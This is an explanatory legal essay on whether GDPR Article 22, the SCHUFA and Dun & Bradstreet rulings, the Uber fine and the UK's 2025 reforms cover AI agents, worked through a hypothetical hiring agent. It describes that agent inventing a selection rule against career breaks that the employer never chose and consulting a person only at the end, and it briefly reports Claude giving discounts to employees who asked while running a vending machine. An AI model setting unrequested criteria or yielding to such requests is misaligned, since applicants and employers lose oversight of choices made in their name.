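# Whether legal definitions of automated decision-making fit general-purpose AI agents

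## How an AI agent can shape a decision it does not make

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computation to make decisions about people. For example, a bank's software refuses a loan, a platform's fraud program deactivates a driver's account, or a benefits office's system calculates a pension. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several US states regulate ADM, and each law sets its scope differently. Many of the definitions are based on software that took in data about a person and returned a score, a rank or a yes-or-no answer. The main issue then was whether a person or the software made the final decision.

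An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own intermediate actions and tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search engine, a database or a mail server). A person often signs the result, and it is then unclear whether the agent made a decision, helped with one or only did clerical work. The answer can determine, among other things, whether the person affected can demand an explanation or a human review.

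### Agents and scoring tools

With a scoring tool, it is fairly easy to say where the decision happens. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual chain, in which an organisation collects data, a model turns them into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. The designers settle the inputs, the calculation and the form of the output before anyone applies.

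An agent starts from an instruction in ordinary language, which may be as loose as "help us fill this post". The model then works in a loop, choosing a step, calling a tool to carry it out and using the result to choose the next step. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that this loop makes a system an agent, however capable the model is. On their account, a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller one that can write to a live database has a lot. They also call all of the system's intermediate actions unforeseeable for the developer, because it generates its steps at run time. That claim is too broad, because a developer who cannot predict the exact steps can still foresee that an agent told to fill a vacancy will sort applicants.

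*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller description, with five traits. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things in the world (for example, by sending an email or editing a record) and adjusts its plan to the results. Agents vary in how much they do unsupervised, and some ask for confirmation before every action. An agent's output is usually free text, so a reader gets a paragraph about a person where a scoring tool would return a number.

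None of this vocabulary has much legal standing. Osmond and Jego compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not use "agent" as a category, but its broad definition of an AI system covers agents. In *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental body, maps the definitions in use. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision, but a single agent is enough to raise the legal problem.

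*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) retells an experiment that illustrates how hard it can be to find "the decision" in an agent's work. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. Claude had repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked for them, but no single output accounted for the loss. A later run with improved models and better oversight went much better in the company's own offices, so these mistakes may not be representative of current agents. In both runs, though, the work consisted of many small choices spread over weeks, any of which could matter.

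### The hiring example

In a hypothetical case that later sections return to, an employer tells a general-purpose agent to help fill a post. The agent writes selection criteria, reads 400 applications and sets aside 310. It summarises the remaining 90, ranks the top 20, and drafts 20 invitations to interview and 380 refusals. A recruiter reads the summaries of the top 20, swaps two names in the ranking and approves everything with one click.

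The case is plausible because Nannini and colleagues include recruitment in their table of the most common uses of agents, and the actions they list (screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews, drafting rejection emails) are almost the same as the steps in this case. The table does not show what share of applicants the recruiter reads about, which here is 5%. The other 380 receive a refusal although nobody at the company has read their application or even the agent's summary of it.

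The agent here is a general-purpose AI system, meaning one built on a model that can serve many purposes, including ones its maker did not specify. The same product might also book the recruiter's train tickets. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes can share an architecture and still be subject to very different legal duties.

In data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which in this case is the employer. The EU AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer as whoever uses it under its own authority. Here the software company that sells the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer, though another firm may supply the underlying model. These roles are often less clear in real supply chains. The UK's data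 protection regulator, the ICO, lists uncertainty about who is responsible for what as one of the new risks of agentic AI. It also warns that organisations may define their purposes for processing data too broadly to leave room for open-ended tasks.

### Where the agent's influence lies

Formally, the recruiter made the final choice, but the agent had already shaped it in at least six ways: through the criteria, what it left out, its wording, the ranking, the letters it drafted and when it asked for approval.

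The criteria probably mattered most, because they applied to all 400 people. Suppose the advertisement asked for "experience in logistics" and the agent turned this into a requirement of three years at a logistics company without a career break. That would exclude a warehouse manager from a supermarket chain and a parent who took two years off work. The employer never chose this rule and may not know it exists.

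The 310 applications disappeared from view, and then each summary dropped most of what its applicant had written. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the second kind of omission can change a decision. They asked language models to rate 300 sections from the quarterly reports of large US companies as bearish, neutral or bullish, first from the full text and then from only a short summary by another model. The rating changed for 31.5% of the sections, compared with 7.0% when the same models reread the full text.

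Much of the trouble came from lost context. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the source material but only 9% of the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context, the models returned to their original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16–19% when the researchers added boilerplate or random facts from the same filing. The experiment used models as readers, not recruiters, and the summaries were about 4% of the original length. A job application is far shorter than a quarterly report and needs less cutting, so the 31.5% figure will not carry over to hiring. Lost context could still matter there, because "two years' experience" reads differently when a summary leaves out the line about the applicant's illness.

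Wording can also tilt a summary that omits nothing important. The same CV could be summarized as "left two jobs within a year" or "was hired away by competitors twice within a year". Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined news summaries by 27 models and found that they often contained more framing of this sort than summaries by people. Such framing may matter most to readers who look no further, such as a recruiter who reads 20 summaries and opens no application. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, and could first open cards with more information. Among those who opened one card or none, choices differed by 19 points depending on whether the options were described as gains or as losses. Among those who opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided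 how many cards to open, and each topic came in only one wording, so the result is suggestive at best.

A ranking affects where the reader looks first. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which text from language models led people to give extra weight to whatever came first, known as a primacy effect, and shifted their purchase decisions. In the hiring example, the ranking also had a cutoff between number 20, who was invited, and number 21, who was refused. The recruiter saw only the candidates above it.

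The agent had also drafted 380 refusal letters, so agreeing took one click. Overturning a single refusal meant finding the file, reading it and rewriting the letter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites earlier work in which experts who used language models accepted the suggestions without much revision. A finished letter encourages this more than a bare score does.

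An agent can also shape a decision by when it consults a person, and this gets less attention than it deserves. The agent came back to the recruiter only once, at the end. If it had stopped after writing the criteria, a two-line correction would have changed the outcome for perhaps dozens of applicants, but by the end the same correction meant starting again.

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers on human decisions with AI support and identifies 17 roles a model can play, including applying criteria, communicating a result and giving a second opinion. In tests on real clinical cases, changing the model's role could alter both its output and the resulting decision. The hiring agent plays several of these roles in one run, and it wrote the criteria it applied.

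One could object to treating software differently from a junior colleague. A colleague who sorted the pile by hand would have shaped the outcome in the same six ways, and rules on automated decisions would not have applied.

### Why the law singles out automated decisions

The oldest answer is in the French data protection act of January 1978, to which *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the rule on automated decisions. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covered decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on automated processing that profiled the person. Public authorities and private bodies could use the profile, but not as their only basis. The next article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results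 used against them.

At the time, people worried about files and the profiles that computers might build from them. In a 1977 Sénat document, critics of the government's bill warned that a mass of disparate data could produce a stereotyped image of a person that contradicted who that person really was.

The European Commission took up the idea in the 1990s and gave two main reasons, which Bygrave quotes. The first was that people should have a part in decisions that matter to them, and they lose it when an institution judges them solely by their "data shadow". The second was that a human decision-maker may give computer results too much weight and abdicate responsibility, because the results have what the Commission in 1992 called an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". This is also the best reply to the objection about the junior colleague, since a manager is more likely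 to question a colleague's advice than a computer's output.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive turned these concerns into a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 1992 commentary, the Commission had given the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely on the results of a computerised psychological test, or who uses the software to rank applicants on that basis alone. The Commission wrote that computers could help, but "human judgement must have its place".

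The Commission feared that officials would defer to the machine, yet the word "solely" suggests that the rule covers only cases where no official plays a real part. Bygrave called the right a house of cards because it does not apply if any one of its conditions is unmet. In 2000 he was already writing about "intelligent agents" that search and filter data for a user. He thought that even if they became very autonomous, the law could probably still attribute their decisions to humans.

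The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the rule as Article 22 (*Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the rule is nicknamed the "Kafka provision" and that courts and regulators had made little use of the 1995 version. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a newer complaint, that Article 22 does not cover language models that shape what people think without any formal decision. The hiring example is easier in one respect because it ends in formal refusals, but it is still difficult to settle how much of what happens before a refusal the law should take into account.

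### Five questions and three tests

Every legal definition in this field has to settle five questions, explicitly or not. Which technology does it cover, and does a chat-based assistant count? Is the decision the refusal letter, the ranking, or the criteria that removed 310 people? What role must a human play, and is reading 20 summaries enough? How serious must the effect on the person be? Whose purpose counts, the provider's in selling a general assistant or the employer's in using it to hire?

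Legislators have mostly used one of three kinds of test to define which tools a law covers. A replacement test, which uses phrases such as "solely automated" or "substantially replace", covers a tool only if it takes the place of human judgement. An influence test, which uses phrases such as "materially influence" or "substantially assist", also covers a tool that contributes enough to a person's decision. A purpose test depends on the system's intended use, as in the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

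The French act of 1978 contained rules similar to the first two. Employers and public authorities could not use the machine as the only basis for a decision, and judges could not use its profile as a basis at all. A dispute about the 380 refusals would centre on the recruiter's reading and the click that followed under the first kind of rule, but it would start with the criteria under a rule closer to the one for judges.

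## What counts as a decision under GDPR Article 22

Article 22 is a replacement test, and most arguments about it concern the word "solely". For agents, the word "decision" matters at least as much. If the only decision in the hiring example is the recruiter's approval, whether Article 22 applies depends on how carefully the recruiter read before approving. But if the agent had already made a decision when it set aside 310 applications, an approval several steps later may not change that.

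### The structure of the article

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, interpreted this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The Court also held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes the right. Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change that reading.

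The restriction on solely automated decisions has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

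Controllers must also disclose that they use automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved", when they obtain the data and when the person asks. The CJEU explained this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. The credit company told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested her credit was very good. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year.

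The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, and the complexity of the process did not excuse the lack of a clear explanation. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

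A log of every tool call an agent makes would therefore not be a sufficient explanation. A rejected applicant could use a sentence such as "you would have passed this stage without the career break", but a true one may be difficult to produce, because a language model's later account of its reasons may not match the procedure it applied. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also expects agents to create "more pronounced obstacles" to explanation, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*.

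A second problem arises when an employer's agent writes the criteria after the applications arrive, because the employer cannot put them in the privacy notice that applicants see when they apply. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a 2022 case in which the Swedish regulator fined the payment company Klarna and held that a privacy notice must state which circumstances always lead to a refusal, as well as the types of data used.

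Article 22 applies only if there is a "decision", which the GDPR does not define. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the example of "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) quotes Bygrave's definition, under which deciding about a person ordinarily means adopting a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards them. Bygrave distinguishes this from stages that merely prepare or support a decision. An agent that marks an application "unsuitable" has taken a stance in this sense, but it is less clear that an agent has done so when it condenses a CV to five lines.

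### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing them with groups of people who have similar characteristics. It sends this score to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

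The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision, even though a bank decided on the loan.

On the first of the three conditions, the CJEU held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation, because the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and Recital 71 includes measures. On the second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that a score with such a "determining role" significantly affects the person it describes.

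The Court then considered what would happen if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. OQ could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but the bank generally would not have it. The Court saw this as a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies could circumvent the article by splitting the work between them.

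It therefore ruled that calculating the score is itself automated decision-making when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. This made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provided one. It had already doubted this because the German provision regulated the use of scores, not their creation.

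Oddly, under the ruling, whether a score is a decision depends on what somebody else later does with it. The same score could be a decision if a bank follows it but not if another bank treats it as a minor factor. A week after the judgment, the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that it was less clear why a score should be a decision than why the other elements were present. It also noted that the Court had relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave.

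Scholars disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it brings many AI scoring services under Article 22, even where a human elsewhere nominally makes the decision. Mike goes further, extending it to any algorithmic assessment that significantly shapes a later outcome. The Court's answer is narrower. It covers a probability value produced by a credit agency and strongly relied on by a third party, so an argument about agents has to build on the reasoning behind that answer.

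### From a credit score to a shortlist

Applied to the hiring example, the argument runs as follows.

1. A step before the final outcome can itself be a decision.
2. The agent produces its shortlist or summary automatically, by assessing people from their personal data.
3. The recruiter draws strongly on it.
4. It therefore significantly affects the applicants, as the score affected OQ.

If all four hold, the shortlist or summary is itself an automated decision, and the recruiter's later approval does not take it outside Article 22.

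An agent's summary may not count as a decision because it is not a probability value. This distinction hardly matters for a ranked shortlist, since the agent has ordered people by predicted suitability and could have printed a number next to each name. It would be strange if an employer could avoid Article 22 by omitting the number. The CJEU also wrote that the concept of a decision can include "a number of acts which may affect the data subject in many ways".

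Summaries are harder to classify. "Six years in warehouses, two employers, a break from 2021 to 2023" is factual, but "limited relevant experience" is an evaluation. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, whether or not the result is a number. Real summaries will often contain both facts and evaluation. A court could reasonably treat a summary that recommends against an applicant as a decision and a bare list of jobs as preparation, but many cases in between would be uncertain.

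The employer could also point out that no third party is involved. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the CJEU tied its concern about a gap to a situation with "three stakeholders". Here the employer both runs the agent and makes the hiring decision, so an applicant knows whom to ask. But there could still be a gap between two stages within the company. If the shortlist were mere preparation and the recruiter's review were thorough enough to make the final refusal a human decision, the employer would owe no explanation of the agent's logic under Article 22.

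Mike reports that the Italian data protection authority treated the delivery company Deliveroo's automated ranking of its own riders as a decision under Article 22, because the ranking controlled access to the busiest shifts. This gives some support for applying the article within one organisation, but it does not bind courts elsewhere, and SCHUFA does not settle the point. The SCHUFA ruling would fit much better if a recruitment agency ran the agent and sold the shortlist to the employer, since the agency's position would then be much like SCHUFA's.

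Proving strong reliance may be the hardest part in practice. The CJEU did not have to investigate it, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that low scores almost always led to refusals. Soon afterwards, an article on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, raised the question of how to interpret "draws strongly" in practice. An applicant sees only their own refusal and cannot tell how often the recruiter departs from the agent's list, but the employer can check its logs of what the agent proposed and what the recruiter approved.

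In the hiring example, these logs would be strong evidence against the employer, because the recruiter changed none of the 380 proposed refusals and only swapped two names among the 20 people who would all have been invited anyway. Other cases will be less clear. If a recruiter reinstates 30 of the 310 rejected applicants after reading their files, the employer could reasonably argue that the filter only gave advice.

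Statistics may not always be necessary. Mike describes a 2021 Portuguese case about exam software that would give each student a fraud score for professors to consider. The university was still planning to use the software, so there were no statistics yet. The regulator reasoned that professors without guidance on interpreting the scores could end up routinely confirming them. A recruiter who gets a ranked list and no criteria for departing from it is in a similar position.

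The remaining doubt is whether an omission can count as a decision. OQ could point to a score. If the agent never mentioned the warehouse manager's application, the manager can still point to the 310 applications the agent left out when it forwarded 90 of the 400 it received. That set is itself an output, and each person in it received a letter.

An omission inside a summary leaves less evidence, but the ordinary right of access covers personal data that a controller generates. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU pointed CK to that right for the credit profile itself. If the employer has kept the summary, an applicant could therefore ask for it and compare it with the CV, whether or not Article 22 applies. A person whom the agent never found because it searched a professional network with the wrong keywords has no comparable recourse. That person has no letter or summary, and may never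 learn that there was a vacancy.

### Decisions made in stages

Two years before SCHUFA, *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examined systems that combine several automated and manual stages. It identified five complications for Article 22, which also appear in legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review of the article in the online journal Jotwell. All five occur in the hiring example.

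- Human input may be adequate overall but miss a subset of people. The recruiter considered 20 applicants, and the other 380 got no attention.
- It is unclear where the decision is. It could be the filter, the ranking or the approval.
- A step may count because of what it could do to people or only because of what it did. The ranking could have cost the third-placed applicant an interview, but it did not. If potential effects count, all 400 applicants may have rights, and otherwise only the 380 who lost out.
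- An early automated step can rule out an outcome before any person gets involved. A careful recruiter cannot invite someone who is not on the list.
- Attention to the final step can distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

Binns and Veale concluded that courts and regulators would struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. In SCHUFA, the court has since held that a step before the final decision can itself be a decision. But the facts were unusually convenient, because one score went to one recipient and a poor score led almost automatically to refusal. Binns and Veale's pessimism still seems justified for an agent that takes 50 small steps, of which perhaps five matter.

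Davis and Schwemer were more optimistic. Writing shortly before the judgment, they argued that "decision" should include recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result for a person. Their test case was LEGALESE, a planned tool that would find similar past cases for an official deciding, for example, on a welfare benefit.

They considered the objection that such a broad reading makes the word "solely" pointless, since legislators would have had no reason to limit the article to solely automated decisions if it also applied to processes with meaningful human involvement. They answered that a decision with human input stays outside the article, but a separate, fully automated decision may come before it, and "solely" applies to that earlier decision. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it asked only whether SCHUFA had produced the score automatically and did not examine what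 the bank's staff had done.

On their view, courts would mainly ask how much the automated step affects the person, and would no longer need to measure how meaningful the human review was. This is attractive for agents because it avoids an argument about whether a click counts as review. However, the test then depends heavily on effect. LEGALESE retrieves other people's cases and may not assess the claimant at all, yet a misleading selection could change the result. If any influential output is a decision, so is a search result, and there is almost no distinction left between making a decision and preparing one.

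Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, doubts that the category of "automated decisions" is worth keeping. She draws on fieldwork about migration and asylum systems in Europe, where software is usually used for parts of a decision and officials do the rest. From 2015 to 2020, for instance, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, based partly on nationality. Applicants rated as riskier faced closer scrutiny. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

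Palmiotto proposes a taxonomy of the ways automation enters decision-making, to identify which fundamental rights are at stake and which sector-specific laws apply alongside the GDPR. This may work well for an official's visa decision, because public bodies already have duties to give reasons and treat people equally. A private employer has fewer such duties, so a rejected job applicant would depend more on Article 22 or on discrimination law.

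Mike tries to keep Article 22 and adapt it. Under his cumulative doctrine, a series of minor automated steps can together amount to a decision, and courts should look at the substance of a process if a controller splits it up to avoid one decisive moment. The doctrine describes an agent's work rather well, but his evidence comes mainly from gig-economy platforms that repeatedly rank or penalise the same workers. Steps accumulate differently when a single recruitment passes through filtering, summarising and ranking, and none of the rulings he discusses dealt with such a case.

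### Carrying out a decision already taken

Kiril Kalev and Danica Vranjanin, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, think lawyers already classify too many things as automated decisions. If a website accepts only credit cards issued in the United States and automatically declines a European one, they argue, a person made that decision when setting the rule, and the software merely executes it. Otherwise, even an email service that rejects a wrong password would be making an automated decision.

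They apply this to hiring. If a manager has decided to consider only people with a degree and three years' experience, and the advertisement says so, a tool that filters out everyone else carries out the manager's decision. They acknowledge that the data protection commissioner of Saxony took a different view in 2019, treating automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even when the criteria were predetermined. They think that should not be the default.

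Regulators have applied Article 22 even to systems that follow simple rules or use parameters set by employees. Mike cites a 2019 Finnish decision that applied the article to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically excluded credit applicants based on an age threshold. In 2021 the Italian authority rejected the delivery platform Foodinho's argument that its system fell outside the article because employees had set the parameters by hand. Once the system was running, it applied those parameters to individual riders without anyone reviewing each case.

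The password example shows that Article 22 needs some limit, but Recital 71 already suggests one, since it describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. That limit would leave out password checks, which evaluate nothing about the person, but would still cover excluding people by age or work history.

The disagreement matters less for agents than it first appears, because Kalev and Vranjanin concede that a genuine automated decision can occur when a person sets a broad goal and the algorithm determines which data to use and how. This happens when an employer asks an agent for help filling a post and the agent invents a rule against career breaks. Nobody had already decided on that rule, so the agent was not executing a human decision.

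Their view could still help an employer who writes strict criteria and tells the agent to apply them. Even then, the agent may have to interpret the criteria, for example by determining whether running a supermarket's warehouse counts as "experience in logistics". A flowchart will not answer that question, so a language model that answers it for 400 people is exercising a good deal of judgement.

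### Whose decision it is

Deciding how to process personal data is part of a controller's role, but Ana Beduschi, a law professor, argues that an AI agent does not become a controller by choosing the method. In a study described in the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds* (2026), she argues that agents remain tools that people or organisations deploy, although they may select methods, task sequences and strategies in ways that make responsibility harder to trace.

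Spain's regulator, the AEPD, agrees in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance for organisations that use agents to process personal data. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, under this guidance, the organisation that deploys an agent and determines the purposes and "essential means" of the processing is legally responsible for the operations the agent carries out.

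The employer in the hiring example can still be the controller even though it did not write the selection criteria, which seem fairly essential to a selection and so might count as "essential means". It set the goal, handed over the applications and could have fixed the criteria at any time. Leaving the method open was also a choice about means. The stronger argument is the practical one that a controller has to answer access requests and pay fines, which software cannot do. If an agent could be a controller, an employer could also avoid its duties by giving vaguer instructions.

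An employer can accept that its AI agent is only a tool and still have to treat the agent's output as an automated decision. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what a decision is based on, and an organisation can be responsible for a decision that none of its employees made.

Responsibility is also difficult to exercise in advance. The law firm Bristows asks in *Spotlight on agentic AI* how an organisation can assess the risks of processing when it has left the details to an agent. It suggests there may have to be limits on what the agent can do. In the hiring example, one limit would be to make the agent stop for approval once the criteria are set.

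### The hiring example, step by step

The AEPD does not treat every agentic workflow as an Article 22 decision. But it wants organisations to assess actions that affect people indirectly or through later processes, according to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*. That means looking at each step separately.

Writing the criteria is probably not a decision under Article 22, even though it had the largest influence. The article's heading refers to "individual" decision-making, and a rule for all 400 applicants is not yet about any one of them. *Beyond Accuracy* criticises this focus on individual instances because it misses collective effects. A rule against career breaks, for example, may disadvantage parents as a group before the agent opens any CVs. Once the agent applies the criteria, however, they become part of the "procedure and principles" that the employer has to explain.

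Of the agent's actions, setting aside the 310 applications is the most likely to count as a decision under Article 22. The agent assessed each person, reached a negative conclusion and removed them from the recruiter's view. This closely resembles the e-recruiting example in Recital 71. An applicant would hardly need to rely on SCHUFA, because only one click separated the filter from the refusal.

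The recruiter read only 20 of the 90 summaries, and all 20 of those people received invitations. The other 70 summaries could have done harm only if the agent used them to produce the ranking, in which case they were inputs to a later step. The summaries would matter more if the recruiter had read all 90 and chosen 20 people from them. A slanted summary could then keep someone from getting an interview, and a court would have to decide whether a few lines of prose can be a decision.

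Of the agent's outputs, the ranking is the most like a credit score. It affected applicants through the cutoff after number 20, which the recruiter did not change. The applicant ranked 21st has a good argument that the ranking was a decision. The applicant ranked second, who was invited, has a much weaker argument unless potential effects count.

Drafting letters is clerical work if the outcome is already fixed. Sending them is more serious, because a refusal is hard to take back once an applicant has read it and accepted another job. Freshfields reports that the AEPD wants particular attention paid to irreversible actions such as sending communications. According to PPC Land, the AEPD also has a broader category of "other automated actions", which may carry risks without meeting the Article 22 threshold. A letter the agent sends to the wrong person would belong in that category.

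The 380 refusals are decisions on any reading, since each one ends a person's application. If a court considers only the refusals, and not the filter or the ranking, the case depends on whether the recruiter's single click was enough to make them human decisions.

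## How much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules

In the hiring example, a person approved all 380 refusals. Under a replacement test, that approval could take the refusals outside the rules altogether, depending on what kind of approval counts. The EU, the UK and California all require more than a signature, but they word the requirement differently and attach different consequences to it.

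### "Solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let any employer avoid the article by having someone press a button at the end. The working party was the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities before the GDPR took effect, and its guidelines do not bind courts.

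The authorities wrote that a controller cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider "all the relevant data". Controllers should also record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

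The phrase "actual influence" is a little awkward, because a loan officer who studies 50 files and agrees with the software on every one has changed no outcomes, yet it would be odd to call that review fabricated. The authorities were presumably thinking of a reviewer who would not have changed a wrong result either. Careful and careless reviewers who agree with the software produce the same outcomes, so a regulator would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as which files the reviewer opened and for how long.

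The timing of human review also matters. In one of the guidelines' examples, an algorithm decides on an online loan and the applicant gets the result without any "prior and meaningful assessment by a human". That decision is solely automated, even if the applicant is offered human review afterwards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report on human review, distinguishes between review that determines whether a decision is solely automated and review that data protection law requires of the organisation. An employer who reads complaints from rejected applicants may be carrying out the required review well, even though no human assessed the applications before they were rejected.

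The guidelines also discuss an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot realistically find suitable candidates without a fully automated first sift. The authorities accepted that this could be necessary for entering into a contract, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22. They therefore treated the sift as automated decision-making even though it only produced a shortlist. The example is less helpful to an employer with 400 applications. At two minutes each, a person could look through them all in under 14 hours, so it would be hard to argue that automation was necessary.

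### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for breaking the rule on solely automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about how it made them. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities coordinate their work, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when they detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while deactivated.

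The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to the AP, the company has since stopped the violations.

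On the AP's account of the facts, this is an easy case. The software detected a low rating and the account was deactivated without human involvement. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Nobody looked at anything about the 380 rejected applicants before they received their refusals either, which makes their position similar to the drivers' apart from the click. An employer could answer that the recruiter did look first, but the recruiter looked only at 20 summaries, all of people who got interviews.

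An earlier Dutch case is closer to the hiring example. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the software's findings, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic. The judgment shows that a court can examine whether a human review was meaningful, although Uber's reviewers were at least considering one driver at a time.

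### "No meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition puts the main idea of the European guidelines into law. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must also consider "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling". The hiring agent evaluated people's suitability for a job, which is profiling, so this factor counts against the employer.

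The same section of the Act contains a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The recruiter had such an opportunity, since they could have declined on the approval screen. Parliament chose not to use that wording for employers, which is a good argument that an unused power to intervene does not count as meaningful involvement.

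The UK partly offset its stricter definition by loosening the rules for solely automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at TLT, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Employers can generally make such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the EU rule, employers would first need one of the three exceptions.

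Stricter limits remain if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. If the agent used information about an applicant's illness, the employer would need either explicit consent to use all the personal data behind the decision, or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. An employer who never wrote the selection criteria may not know whether the agent used such information.

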